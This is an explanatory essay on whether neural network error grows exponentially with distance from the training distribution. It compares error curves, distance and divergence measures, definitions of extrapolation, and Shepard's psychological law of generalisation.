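# Does neural network error grow exponentially with distance from the training distribution?

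## The claim and the curves it competes with

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which are set by training on examples. Theorists treat these examples as random draws from a probability distribution, called the training distribution. New data from the same distribution are in-distribution, and data from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). A network's generalisation error is its expected error on examples outside its training set, which here are mostly OOD. Most researchers agree that networks usually do worse on OOD data, but they agree much less on how fast error rises as the data become less like the training data. One proposal is that error grows exponentially with distance, particularly semantic distance, which is the difference in meaning between two items.

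Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then tested on cartoons. The inputs have changed, but a cartoon cat is still labeled a cat. This is covariate shift, which Packt's *Being robust against dataset shift* defines as a change in the distribution of the inputs X while P(Y|X), the probability of each answer given the input, stays constant.

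The correct labels can also change. 1Cademy's *Arbitrary Distribution Shift*, a page of study notes on the same textbook, describes an extreme case in which the pictures stay the same and every label flips. A perfect classifier's error would rise from 0% to 100%. The distance between inputs cannot account for that increase, so a law that ties error to distance has to assume covariate shift or something close to it.

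Write d for the distance of the test data from the training distribution and E₀ for the error at distance zero. The exponential claim is then

E(d) = E₀ · exp(kd)

where k is a positive constant. One more unit of distance multiplies the error by exp(k), whether it is the first unit or the tenth, and the error doubles every 0.69/k units. Taking logarithms gives ln E(d) = ln E₀ + kd, which is a straight line with slope k. That provides a cheap test: plot the error on a logarithmic axis against distance on an ordinary one and see whether the points lie on a line.

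*Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) applies the test to a different quantity, the mutual information (a measure of statistical dependence) between parts of artificial languages, which falls with distance. The measured points visibly deviated from the fitted exponential lines, especially at the medium and high settings of a temperature parameter. At every temperature, a power law had a smaller error on the logarithmic scale than an exponential.

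### Two readings of an exponential penalty

"Exponential penalty" can also mean that success decays exponentially with distance d. Each unit of distance then multiplies the success rate by the same factor below one, so success is exp(−kd) and error is 1 − exp(−kd). With a factor of 0.8, error at distances 0 to 5 is 0, 20, 36, 49, 59 and 67%. It rises by 20 percentage points over the first unit of distance and by 8 over the fifth.

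"Performance falls off exponentially" can mean either that error grows exponentially or that success decays exponentially, and the two have opposite practical implications. If error grows exponentially, a small departure from the training data adds little error and a large one adds a great deal. If success decays exponentially, the first step away does the most damage, and each further step does less. Roger Shepard's law, the best-known exponential law in psychology, describes decay.

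Several other curves rise with distance. In the table, S₀ is the success rate at distance zero, C is a ceiling, and a, p, m and t are constants.

| Curve | Error at distance d | Effect of moving further out |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth of error | E₀ · exp(kd) | Each unit multiplies the error by the same factor |
| Exponential decay of success | 1 − S₀ · exp(−kd) | Each unit removes the same fraction of the remaining successes |
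| Linear | E₀ + ad | Each unit adds the same amount |
| Power law | E₀ + a·d^p | Each doubling of distance multiplies the added error by 2^p |
| Logistic | C / (1 + exp(−k(d − m))) | Error rises slowly, then fastest at m, then flattens towards C |
| Threshold | E₀ up to t, a much higher value beyond | Nothing happens until t, then error jumps |

A straight line is the usual choice. *CaliPPer* (2026), a method for judging models that predict molecular binding, sorts test items into four to eight bins by distance, fits a regression line through them, and reports its slope as the rate of degradation. With so few points, it would be hard to fit a more complex curve. Theoretical bounds are often additive too. *Into the danger zone* (2026) describes the common type as the in-distribution error plus a term for the distance between the two distributions, and as meaningful only for small shifts.

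A strong correlation between distance and error does little to distinguish these curves. *MIST* (2025), which trains a network to estimate mutual information, found that an input's average distance to its ten nearest training embeddings (the network's internal vectors for the training inputs) strongly predicted squared error. A line, a power law and an exponential would all produce that finding. Seven evenly spaced points on the doubling curve 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 still have a linear correlation of 0.88 with distance, which might suggest a line to a reader who saw only the coefficient.

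### The ceiling on error rates

Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of in-distribution inputs and its error doubles with each unit of distance. Its error would reach 64% after six units and 128% after seven, which is impossible. On a balanced yes-or-no task, even 64% is worse than random guessing, which errs half the time. Error rates can therefore grow exponentially only while they are well below their maximum, and they must follow some other curve as they approach it.

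The simplest fix is to let the odds of error, E/(1 − E), grow exponentially instead of the error itself. The error then follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. If the error starts at 1% and the odds double at each step, it rises to 2.0, 3.9, 7.5, 13.9, 24.4, 39.3 and 56.4%. For the first three doublings, it stays within about half a percentage point of the pure exponential. An experimenter whose data stopped there would need very precise measurements to tell the two curves apart, and might report exponential growth in good faith.

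Squared error has no such limit, because a network that predicts a price or a temperature can be wrong by any amount. Exponential growth is therefore at least possible, and mathematicians have proved something close to it for some older families of models. *Optimal Extrapolation Bounds for Sparse Fourier Sums* (2026) considers a signal made of at most n frequencies and a model of the same kind, fitted on the interval from −1 to 1. In a margin of width δ on either side, the squared error can be up to e^(O(n√δ)) times the squared error inside the interval (e raised to some constant times n√δ). For margins between 1/n² and 1, this bound is essentially the best possible.

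That is a worst case for Fourier models and provides little direct evidence about neural networks. It also doesn't quite match the claim, because the exponent grows with the square root of distance rather than distance itself. On a logarithmic axis, the bound flattens as distance increases, while exponential growth would be a straight line. The same paper points out that, for model classes in general, a small error inside the interval gives no information about the error outside it.

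### Relabelling the distance

The Fourier bound would become a plain exponential if we measured distance by √δ. A change of distance can do this to any error curve E(d) that keeps rising. If we define a new distance u = ln(E(d)/E₀)/k, then E = E₀ · exp(ku). For example, an error that starts at 1% and grows by one percentage point per unit of distance reaches 2% at distance 1, 4% at distance 3 and 8% at distance 7. If we relabel distances 0, 1, 3 and 7 as 0, 1, 2 and 3, the same network's error doubles with every unit.

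Redefining distance can turn any continuously rising error curve into an exponential one. This matters little for physical lengths, which have standard units, but it is a serious problem for semantic distance, which has no natural unit. Researchers estimate semantic distance from embeddings or from people's similarity judgements, and several formulas for turning two embeddings into one number are equally defensible. An exponential law therefore has content only if researchers choose the distance measure before looking at the errors. Otherwise, the result shows only that error increases with distance. The law would have much more content if the same measure also gave straight lines on a logarithmic error axis for other models and tasks.

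### How a short range hides the shape

Even after a distance measure is chosen, data from a narrow range may not be enough to determine the shape of the error curve. Osei (2026) gives a clear example in *Fairness Under Prediction Error in Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines*. Osei varies the noise, σ, in a model's predictions and explicitly leaves distribution shift aside, so the example is relevant only to curve-fitting. An optimiser divides a budget among members of two groups and must give both groups equal benefit according to the predictions. Osei studies the gap in true benefit that remains.

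Osei first varied σ from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.2, with 100 random runs at each value, and fitted five forms: a line, a square root, a power law, and two curves that level off, cσ/(k + σ) and c(1 − exp(−σ/τ)). Only the square root clearly failed. The power law had an exponent of about 0.97, so it was practically a line. The two levelling curves fitted somewhat better, but they would bend appreciably only at values of σ far above the tested range (k about 16, τ about 8.3), so Osei could not tell real saturation from a slight curve with these data.

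Osei then extended the range to σ = 20. The straight line's error was now thirty times that of the best fit, c(1 − exp(−σ/τ)) with τ near 3.95, which is the shape error takes when success decays exponentially. Relying on the short sweep would have meant overestimating the distance at which the curve flattens by a factor of two. Osei also had a reason to expect a ceiling before fitting any curves. No one in the model can receive more than a full allocation, so the gap cannot grow forever. The same argument applies to error rates, which cannot exceed 100%.

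Averaging can also disguise the shape of the curve. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) reports a suspicion that the familiar power law in human learning curves is an artefact of averaging people who each follow an exponential. The same arithmetic applies to networks. Suppose that with each unit of distance, the success rate halves for half of all inputs and falls by only a tenth for the rest. Average success then runs 100, 70, 53, 43, 36%. The ratio between neighbouring values climbs from 0.70 to 0.84, so the average bends on a logarithmic plot even though each component is a straight line. A bent plot of averages is therefore weaker evidence against an exponential than it looks.

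The same work fits each candidate curve to all the observations but the last and compares the curves' predictions for that one, a sensible check for small samples. The equivalent for error against distance would be to hold back the furthest test sets.

There is also no strong reason to expect the same type of curve to fit best everywhere. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) reviews similar comparisons for error against the number of training examples, which researchers have been making for much longer. Power laws usually fit best. But in one study it covers, neural networks trained on four synthetic datasets had exponential learning curves on the two with binary features and power-law curves on the two with real-valued features.

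### Who has stated the claim

Nobody appears to have stated the exponential claim carefully for neural networks in general, which would mean choosing a distance measure in advance, specifying the range over which the claim should hold, and fitting rival curves to the same data. Popular versions tend to describe a threshold. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, writes that generative AI fails on things "far enough from the space of trained examples", but he doesn't give a rate. The machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard says in *Podcast Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* that a language model goes "from being incredibly clever to, like, worse than stupid" once he leaves its training data, which, taken literally, describes a sudden drop in performance.

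Hay and Sharon (2024) state the claim most directly in *Function Extrapolation with Neural Networks and Its Application for Manifolds*, where they write, "we expect the error to grow exponentially outside the given domain". They limit the claim to cases where only the function's regularity (roughly, its smoothness) is known, and they cite mathematical bounds on extending functions in support. They did not measure this growth on trained networks, and their own method aims to avoid it by using further knowledge of the function.

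The closest measured case is in chemistry. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs*, Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues (2025) trained a generative model to estimate how probable a pairing of protein and small molecule is under the training distribution. They compared that likelihood with the errors of a separate network that predicts how tightly the pair binds. They report "approximate exponential behavior" in the errors as the log-likelihood falls, but call the fitted curves a rough guide to the expected error.

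However, Graber and colleagues' horizontal axis is already logarithmic. An error that grows exponentially in −ln q, where q is the likelihood, grows as a power of 1/q, so the same points support either an exponential law or a power law, depending on whether distance is defined as −ln q or 1/q. They also left one of their nine test sets out of the comparison. That set contained a protein family absent from training, and the generative model had scored its structurally simple complexes as more typical than the training data.

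## Interpolation, extrapolation and how distance is measured

The errors that Graber and colleagues report fit either an exponential or a power law, depending on how likelihood is converted into distance. Other kinds of distance also depend on the definition chosen, and so does the more basic question of whether an input is inside or outside the training data.

With one input variable, it is easy to tell whether an input is inside the range of the training data. A model trained to price flats of 50 to 200 square metres interpolates at 120 and extrapolates at 300. A photograph has thousands of input variables, at least one for each pixel, and the same picture can be inside the training data by one researcher's definition and outside it by another's.

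### The convex hull

The usual definition of interpolation and extrapolation uses the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training points, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Predicting at an input inside the hull is interpolation, and predicting at one outside it is extrapolation. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) adopts this definition and reports finding no earlier definition in the machine-learning literature.

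Neural networks almost always extrapolate by this definition, as Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. Suppose the data have d variables and follow a standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. A typical point is about √d standard deviations from the centre, which is 10 when d = 100. The hull can enclose that point only if some training point is at least as far out in the same direction. The chance that a random draw is that far out in that direction is roughly e^(−d/2), so the training set needs about e^(d/2) points to include one, or about 5 × 10²¹ when d = 100.

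Brazitikos, Giannopoulos and Pafis (2022), in *Threshold for the expected measure of random polytopes*, prove that the transition is sharp. With N training points, the hull contains almost none of the distribution while ln N is well below a certain value, and almost all of it once ln N is well above. That value is d/2 for Gaussian data. For points spread evenly through a cube, the required sample is about 2.14^d, or 10³³ at d = 100. For a ball, the leading term of their formula gives roughly 10⁹⁹. A ball needs so many points because nearly all of its volume is close to the surface. In 100 dimensions, the outer 5% of the radius contains 99.4% of the volume. Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou (2020) show in *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* that a broad family of distributions also requires at least exponentially many points.

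Balestriero and colleagues give a much smaller threshold of 2^(d/2)/d for points drawn evenly from a ball, which is about 10¹³ at d = 100. They credit it to a 1988 theorem by Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi, but that theorem gives the sample size at which at least one point is likely to fall inside the hull of the others, which is around 2^(d/2), give or take a power of d. At d = 100, a hull with one interior point among about 10¹⁵ is very far from containing nearly every new point. The mistake doesn't hurt their conclusion, because the correct requirement is far larger.

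All of these numbers grow at least exponentially with the number of dimensions, and the number required for a ball grows even faster. None of them involves a network's error or the distance between a test point and the training data, so they don't support the claim that error grows exponentially with distance.

Balestriero and colleagues also counted how many test images fall inside the hull for three standard datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). They reduced the number of dimensions by cropping images to the centre or shrinking them. As they kept more dimensions, the share of images inside the hull fell exponentially and was negligible long before the images reached full size. Embeddings gave similar results. ResNet18, an image network, represents each picture by 512 numbers, from which they picked 10, 20 or 30 at random.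 The hull contained 90% of ImageNet test images with 10 numbers, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30.

Image classifiers nevertheless label most such test images correctly. If nearly every input is outside the hull, being outside can't distinguish the inputs a network gets wrong from those it gets right. Images inside the hull can also be unfamiliar. A half-and-half blend of a cat photograph and a truck photograph from the training set is inside by definition, but it may not resemble any training image. Balestriero and colleagues also conclude that this definition of extrapolation is a poor indicator of how well a network generalises.

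Measuring how far an image is from the training set's convex hull might be more useful than only checking whether it is inside. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* reports that most test images are considerably outside the hull, and *Over-parameterization* (2022) calls the extent of extrapolation "significant yet limited". Error could rise with distance from the hull even though almost every image is outside it.

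### Other definitions of extrapolation

Many researchers picture natural images as lying on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the images have pixels. On this view, a network interpolates when a new input lies on the surface between training examples. Balestriero and colleagues built an artificial case where this definition disagrees with the one based on the convex hull. Their data lie on a one-dimensional path that winds through a space of many dimensions. Almost every new point lies between two training points along the path, but almost none fall inside the hull unless the training set is enormous. The number of training examples needed depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the whole path. The manifold definition is closer to what most people mean by "similar to the training data", but nobody knows the shape of the surface for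 real photographs.

Researchers can also compute the hull from a network's embeddings instead of from pixels. How often new images fall outside it then depends on how many dimensions the embedding has. *Over-parameterization* finds substantial extrapolation even with 64 dimensions. However, Bisla, Saridena and Choromanska (2021), in *A Theoretical-Empirical Approach to Estimating Sample Complexity of DNNs*, forced the final features of image classifiers through a narrow bottleneck and retrained the classifiers. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 (the ten-class version of CIFAR), accuracy stopped improving once the bottleneck had two dimensions. With 50,000 training points from a two-dimensional Gaussian, fewer than one new point in a thousand falls outside the hull. Much the same classifier can therefore be said to extrapolate on nearly every image or on almost none, depending on which representation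 is used to compute the hull.

Researchers can also describe inputs by separate factors, such as object, colour and viewing angle, and check whether a single factor is new. A model trained only on side views of chairs extrapolates in viewing angle when given a view from below. This approach is easy to interpret and gives a natural unit, such as degrees of rotation. It works best for artificial images, where the experimenter sets every factor, and much less well for essays or computer programs, which have no agreed list of factors. It also leaves open how to treat new combinations of familiar values, such as a blue cube when the training set has only red cubes and blue spheres.

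A dispute in March 2026 over Jeremy Howard's remark that language models cannot leave their training distribution centred on new combinations. Howard accepts that the models can produce work that looks very creative, because their training data are so large that they can be combined in countless ways. His example is a C compiler that Anthropic's model Claude wrote in the programming language Rust, which he regards as interpolation because the training data contained existing compilers and plenty of Rust. He compares true extrapolation to extending a curve fitted to points on a page, which shoots off in some wild direction beyond the last point.

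One reply to Howard was that this makes "inside the distribution" too broad to be useful, because it is hard to say what is excluded if the term covers everything people have written plus every abstract recombination of it. Anyone can say after a failure that the model must have left its distribution, but that explains nothing unless they could have predicted the failure. Another reply was that real tasks have so many dimensions that each task has some aspects inside the training data and others outside. Language models' weakness at spatial reasoning, for instance, could come from extrapolating beyond text, from interpolating badly between sparse examples, or from an unsuitable architecture. A third commenter saw no hard boundary and thought that models can extrapolate further with each generation.

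These replies are a problem for the strict version of Howard's claim, but they don't show that distance is irrelevant. Howard's daily experience of sudden failures could reflect a real pattern. To check, someone would have to score tasks for novelty before running the model on them, using a measure of distance with more than two values.

### Distance from a single input

The most direct measure is the distance to the nearest training example:

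D(x) = minᵢ ‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖

where x is the new input, the xᵢ are the training inputs, and f is either the raw input or an embedding. Its main weakness is that distances bunch together in high dimensions. Two random points from a 100-dimensional Gaussian are about 14 units apart, and nearly all pairs are between 11 and 17 apart, so there is little difference between near and far. The measure also depends on sample size. Adding more examples from the same distribution brings the nearest neighbour closer, although the distribution hasn't changed.

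Mahalanobis distance instead measures how far an input is from the mean μ of the training data, in standard deviations, after allowing for correlations between variables:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each variable varies and how the variables vary together. The formula suits data that form a single oval cloud. If the training data form two separate clusters of equal size, the point halfway between their centers has a distance of zero, even though no data lie there. Researchers often reduce this problem by measuring the distance to the nearest class mean instead of the overall mean.

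Density-based measures use a generative model's estimate of p(x), the probability density of the input under the training distribution, and take −ln p(x) as the distance. For text, the usual version is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

where the wᵢ are the n tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

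Density can be misleading as a measure of distance, because a simple input may get a high density without resembling any training example. In *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks*, Ji, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) tested whether a density model for CIFAR-10 could identify photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher distance than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5, but the density model scored 0.084, so in about 92% of pairs it ranked the house number as more typical of CIFAR-10 than an actual CIFAR-10 image. Repetitive text causes a similar problem for perplexity, since a phrase repeated fifty times is very easy to predict.

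Perplexity also makes it easy to create an exponential by accident. It is the exponential of the average surprise per token, so when that surprise rises from 3 to 4, perplexity rises from about 20 to about 55. If error grows linearly with perplexity, it grows exponentially with average surprise.

### Distance between whole distributions

Measuring how far an entire test set is from the training data requires a distance between two distributions. Let the training distribution P have density p and the test distribution Q have density q.

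Wasserstein distance treats probability as a pile of earth and asks how far one would have to move it, on average, to turn one distribution into the other:

W(P, Q) = min E‖x − y‖

The minimum is over all ways of pairing points x from P with points y from Q, and E is the average over pairs. The measure keeps growing as the distributions move apart. However, it requires a sensible distance between individual inputs, and any faults in that distance affect the result. Estimating the measure accurately in many dimensions can also take a huge number of samples.

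Total variation is half the total gap between the two densities:

TV(P, Q) = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions, P and Q, assign to any event. It ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 1 whenever the distributions don't overlap. It is therefore the same for a slightly unfamiliar test set and a bizarre one if neither overlaps with the training distribution.

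Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio, which is how much more probable an input is under the test distribution than under the training distribution:

KL(Q‖P) = ∫ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)) dx

KL divergence is infinite if the test distribution gives any probability to inputs that are impossible under the training distribution. It also changes if P and Q swap places, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. Rényi divergence generalises it with an adjustable order α:

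R_α(Q‖P) = (1/(α − 1)) ln ∫ q(x)^α p(x)^(1−α) dx

As α approaches 1, this becomes KL divergence. A higher α gives more weight to the inputs with the largest density ratios, so a few rare inputs can dominate the result, and the researcher has to justify the choice of α. Theorists use several of these quantities in bounds on error under distribution shift.

A practical alternative to estimating densities is to mix equal numbers of training and test inputs and train a classifier to tell them apart. An accuracy of 50% suggests that the two sets are indistinguishable, and 100% that they are completely separate. The best possible classifier has accuracy (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance, so both measures stop increasing once the distributions no longer overlap. A real classifier may be less accurate than this. It may also rely on a difference that has no effect on the task, such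 as image compression.

Sliding one of two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, away from the other shows how much the choice of distance measure matters.

| Shift in the mean | Wasserstein | KL | Rényi (α = 2) | Total variation | Best classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 | 69% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.68 | 84% |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 0.95 | 98% |
| 8 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 0.9999 | 99.997% |

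A researcher could report exponential, slower or faster error growth from the same network on the same test sets, depending on how distance is measured. Suppose the error starts at 1% and doubles with each unit of Wasserstein distance, at least for the first few units. The growth is exponential in that distance. The first four doublings correspond to increases of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 in KL divergence, so growth is slower than exponential by that measure. Measured against total variation, the error grows faster than exponentially as the distance nears 1.

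### Distance in meaning

Estimates of semantic distance usually start from embeddings. The standard comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle θ between two embedding vectors u and v:

cos θ = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two embeddings. It is quick to compute for millions of items, but the result depends on which model produced the embeddings and what that model learned to treat as similar. Words with opposite meanings often get similar embeddings because they appear in similar sentences. A network may also give a new input almost the same embedding as a familiar one, which hides the novelty the researcher wants to measure.

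The distance formula affects the shape of an error curve. With cosine distance, 1 − cos θ, an angle of 10 degrees gives a distance of 0.015, and 20 degrees gives 0.060. Doubling a small angle roughly quadruples the distance, so an error that grows exponentially with the angle does not grow exponentially with cosine distance.

The alternative is to ask people to rate pairs of items for similarity. The researcher typically turns the average rating s into a distance such as 1 − s/s_max, where s_max is the top of the scale. Human ratings have the advantage of not depending on any network's embeddings, but they are expensive to collect and vary with context. For example, a whale seems closer to a shark in a list of sea creatures than in a list of mammals. The step from 2 to 3 on a rating scale also may not equal the step from 6 to 7. Psychologists have methods for recovering distances from such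 judgements, and Shepard's law concerns distances of this kind.

People's judgements of similarity may also be poor predictors of a network's mistakes. Philipsen and Moeslund (2020) note in *Prediction Confidence from Neighbors* that the similarity an algorithm measures often differs from what people find relevant, and they deliberately measure similarity by the network's internal activity. This probably predicts error better, but it also changes the claim, because distance in a network's embeddings is semantic distance only if the embeddings capture meaning.

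### Error plotted against distance from the training data

Few studies compare error directly with distance to the training examples. Philipsen and Moeslund, who work on automating slaughterhouses, trained an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it) on three-dimensional scans. For each new scan, they plotted the reconstruction error against the distance to the nearest training scan, measured in the compressed space. Error clearly rose with distance, and they propose that the system ask a person for help beyond a set distance. Reconstruction error has no upper limit, so the experiment could reveal exponential growth, but they show only a scatter plot, with no fitted curve.

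Bisla and colleagues start from an explicit formula. They assume that a classifier's probability of error on a test input is

min(1, D/δ)

where D is the distance to the nearest training example in the network's feature space and δ is a radius. The probability of error rises in a straight line until D reaches δ, and every input beyond that is wrong. The ceiling is a little too harsh, since even a random guess among ten classes is right a tenth of the time.

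Bisla and colleagues tested this formula indirectly, through learning curves. As the number of training examples N grows, the typical gap between neighbours in a feature space of m effective dimensions shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/m), so the formula predicts that error shrinks at the same rate. In two dimensions, four times as much data should halve the error. They estimated m with their bottleneck and got values from 1 to 4. They then chose δ to match the measured errors of networks trained on up to half of the data, and predicted the errors for larger training sets.

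The predictions fitted well for MNIST, CIFAR, ImageNet and a steering task with images from a car's cameras, but only once the networks had enough data for error to follow a power law. The fitted radius ranged from 0.003 for the steering network to 17.4 for the MNIST network, so a new network or dataset needs its own fit.

This is decent evidence that distance to neighbours helps explain how error falls as training sets grow, but weak evidence that error rises in a straight line with distance. Bisla and colleagues never plotted error against distance, and they reported in a footnote that squared distance gave similar results. Their test inputs came from the same collections as the training data, so most had close neighbours, where rival curves nearly coincide. At a tenth of the radius δ, the straight line gives an error of 10.0%, the saturating curve 1 − exp(−D/δ) gives 9.5%, and the growing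 exponential exp(D/δ) − 1 gives 10.5%. At the full radius, the three formulas give 100%, 63% and 172%, so distant inputs are needed to distinguish them clearly.

Ji and colleagues did include OOD images. They studied networks built from ReLUs, simple units that are either on or off for a given input. Each pattern of on and off units corresponds to a region of inputs within which the network computes a single linear function. Most test inputs fall in regions with no training examples, so Ji and colleagues gave each region a density by counting training examples in all regions, with less weight for those whose patterns differ more. They then proved an upper bound on a region's smoothed error:

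smoothed training error + c/(ρ√N)

where ρ is the region's share of the density, N is the number of training examples, and c depends only on the desired level of confidence. Halving the density doubles the second term.

The bound helped identify unreliable predictions. When Ji and colleagues discarded the images with the highest bounds, accuracy on the remainder rose by up to 20 percentage points, averaged over different cut-offs. Their score detected OOD images better than the entropy of the network's output (a standard measure of its uncertainty) by an average of 0.018 in AUROC, but was 0.004 worse at detecting mistakes on in-distribution images. Distance from the training data therefore improved on the network's own confidence only for unfamiliar images.

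The inverse relation to density is a property of the bound, not a measured law, despite the "scales with" in the paper's title. The experiments tested only whether the bound ranks images correctly, and any curve that rises as density falls would give the same ranking. The bound's growth with distance also depends heavily on how Ji and colleagues weighted training examples. They used exp(−h²/2s²), where h is the number of units on which two patterns differ and s is a width they tuned on validation data. Far from all training examples, the density falls at about that rate, so the second term of the bound grows roughly as exp(h²/2s²), which is faster than exponential. With the same network and the same errors, a weight of exp(−h/s) would have made this term grow exponentially, and a weight of 1/h would have made it grow linearly.

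## Shepard's exponential law of generalisation in people and animals

Ji and colleagues chose how quickly a training example's influence fades with distance. Psychologists can measure this fading in people and animals by testing how far subjects extend what they learned about one thing to something slightly different. *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science* (Shepard, 1987) proposed that the probability of extending a learned response to a new stimulus falls roughly exponentially with its psychological distance from the old one. This is the established law closest to the exponential claim about neural networks.

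### How Shepard measured psychological distance

In a typical experiment, a pigeon gets food for pecking a key of one colour, and the experimenter counts its pecks when the key has other colours. With people, researchers often record which stimuli they confuse or ask how similar two stimuli are. Shepard summarised confusions between two stimuli A and B as

g = √(p_AB · p_BA / (p_AA · p_BB))

where p_AB is the probability that someone who learned a response to A also makes it to B. Suppose people trained on A respond to A 90% of the time and to B 30% of the time, while those trained on B respond to B 80% of the time and to A 20% of the time. Then g is about 0.29. Dividing by p_AA and p_BB corrects for how reliably people respond to the stimulus they were trained on.

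Multidimensional scaling turns a table of these values into a map. A computer places one point for each stimulus and moves the points until, as nearly as possible, pairs with higher g are closer together. The researcher uses the fewest dimensions that give a good fit, then plots g against the distances on the map.

These distances can differ greatly from physical ones. *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world* (Shepard, 1994) describes a map of pure spectral colours based on people's similarity judgements. Wavelengths run along a line, but the colours formed a circle because people see the two ends of the spectrum as fairly similar. Similarity would therefore fall and then rise again as the difference in wavelength grew, but it fell nearly exponentially with distance on the map. Pigeons' responses to colours also fell nearly exponentially with this distance. Shepard fitted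 each curve by adjusting only its slope.

Other data gave similar curves. *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* lists speech sounds and sizes of circles among Shepard's examples, and *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2023) adds geometric shapes and Morse code signals.

### Why the decline should be exponential

Shepard thought that animals generalise from one stimulus to another because they decide that the two probably belong to the same kind and therefore have the same consequences, not because they can't tell them apart. A person, for example, can easily distinguish a red apple from a green one and still expect both to be edible.

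Suppose a bird eats one berry and finds it nutritious. Berries vary in darkness, and the nutritious ones occupy an interval of unknown length s that includes the first berry. If the first berry is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, the interval also includes a berry at distance d with probability 1 − d/s when s is greater than d, and zero otherwise. The bird doesn't know s, so it averages over possible lengths, giving length s the weight μ²s·exp(−μs):

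g(d) = ∫ (1 − d/s) · μ²s·exp(−μs) ds, from s = d to infinity

= μ² ∫ (s − d) · exp(−μs) ds

= exp(−μd)

The last step substitutes t = s − d, which moves exp(−μd) outside the integral and leaves ∫ t·exp(−μt) dt = 1/μ².

The weights have a natural interpretation. If the bird knows only the average length of such intervals, the least committal assumption (the one with maximum entropy) is that lengths follow the distribution μ·exp(−μs). Longer intervals are more likely to include the first berry, which introduces the factor s. Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, report that the maximum-entropy assumption gives an exact exponential and that other reasonable assumptions give approximate ones.

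Some assumptions give a different curve. If the bird knew that every interval had length 10, its willingness to eat a new berry would fall in a straight line and reach zero at distance 10. A bird unsure of the length would average such lines over the possible lengths, and any such average is straight or steepest at the start. So under this theory, the failure to generalise can't accelerate with distance, whatever the bird believes about the length of the interval.

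### What the law implies about errors

If the learned response is also right for a new stimulus at distance d, the learner fails to make it with probability 1 − exp(−μd), which rises fastest near the original stimulus. To the extent that Shepard's law applies to neural networks at all, it supports the claim that success decays exponentially with distance and is evidence against the claim that error grows exponentially.

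The law also describes willingness to generalise, and generalising is a mistake when the consequence doesn't extend to the new stimulus. Suppose μ is 0.5 and berries are nutritious up to distance 2 from the first one. The bird wrongly rejects 39% of berries at distance 1 and 63% at distance 2. Just beyond distance 2, where the berries are worthless, it wrongly eats 37%, and at distance 4 it eats only 14%. Its error rate rises up to the boundary, drops there, and keeps falling beyond it. An image classifier that must always choose a label can't avoid errors by rejecting unfamiliar images.

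Shepard's derivation also starts from a single example, while networks train on thousands or millions. Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths extended the theory to several examples in 2001, using the size principle, which gives more weight to hypotheses that include fewer objects. If n examples are drawn at random from an interval of length s, their joint probability is proportional to 1/sⁿ, so each new example counts against long intervals. In *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) tested the principle on a varied collection of datasets and found it broadly applicable.

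If the examples span a range r, one common choice of prior gives the probability that the interval continues for at least a further distance d on one side as

(1 + d/r)^−(n−1)

With 10 examples, the chance that the interval extends beyond them by at least a tenth of their range is 42%, falling to less than 1 in 10,000 with 100 examples. The chance falls with distance as a power law, although near the edge of the examples this is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. Willingness to generalise still falls fastest at the edge, but the rate now depends on how many examples the learner has seen.

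### Whether the law is circular

Shepard argues that the data, not the scaling method, determine the shape of the generalisation curve. The law might otherwise seem true by construction, because psychological distance is inferred from the same behaviour that the law describes, and relabelling distance can make any steadily falling curve exponential. But multidimensional scaling assumes only that similarity falls with distance, so it would recover a straight line or a Gaussian if the data had that shape.

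This works because the distances have to fit together on one map. Suppose three tones are evenly spaced along a line, with neighbours 1 unit apart and the outer two 2 units apart. Replacing each distance with its square root gives 1, 1 and 1.41, and no three points on a line have those distances. With 20 stimuli on a two-dimensional map, 190 distances depend on only 40 coordinates, so the distances can rarely be transformed like this and still fit the map.

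The defence depends on keeping the number of dimensions small. The relabelled tones fit in two dimensions, as the corners of a right-angled triangle. A researcher who adds dimensions freely can again choose among several curves.

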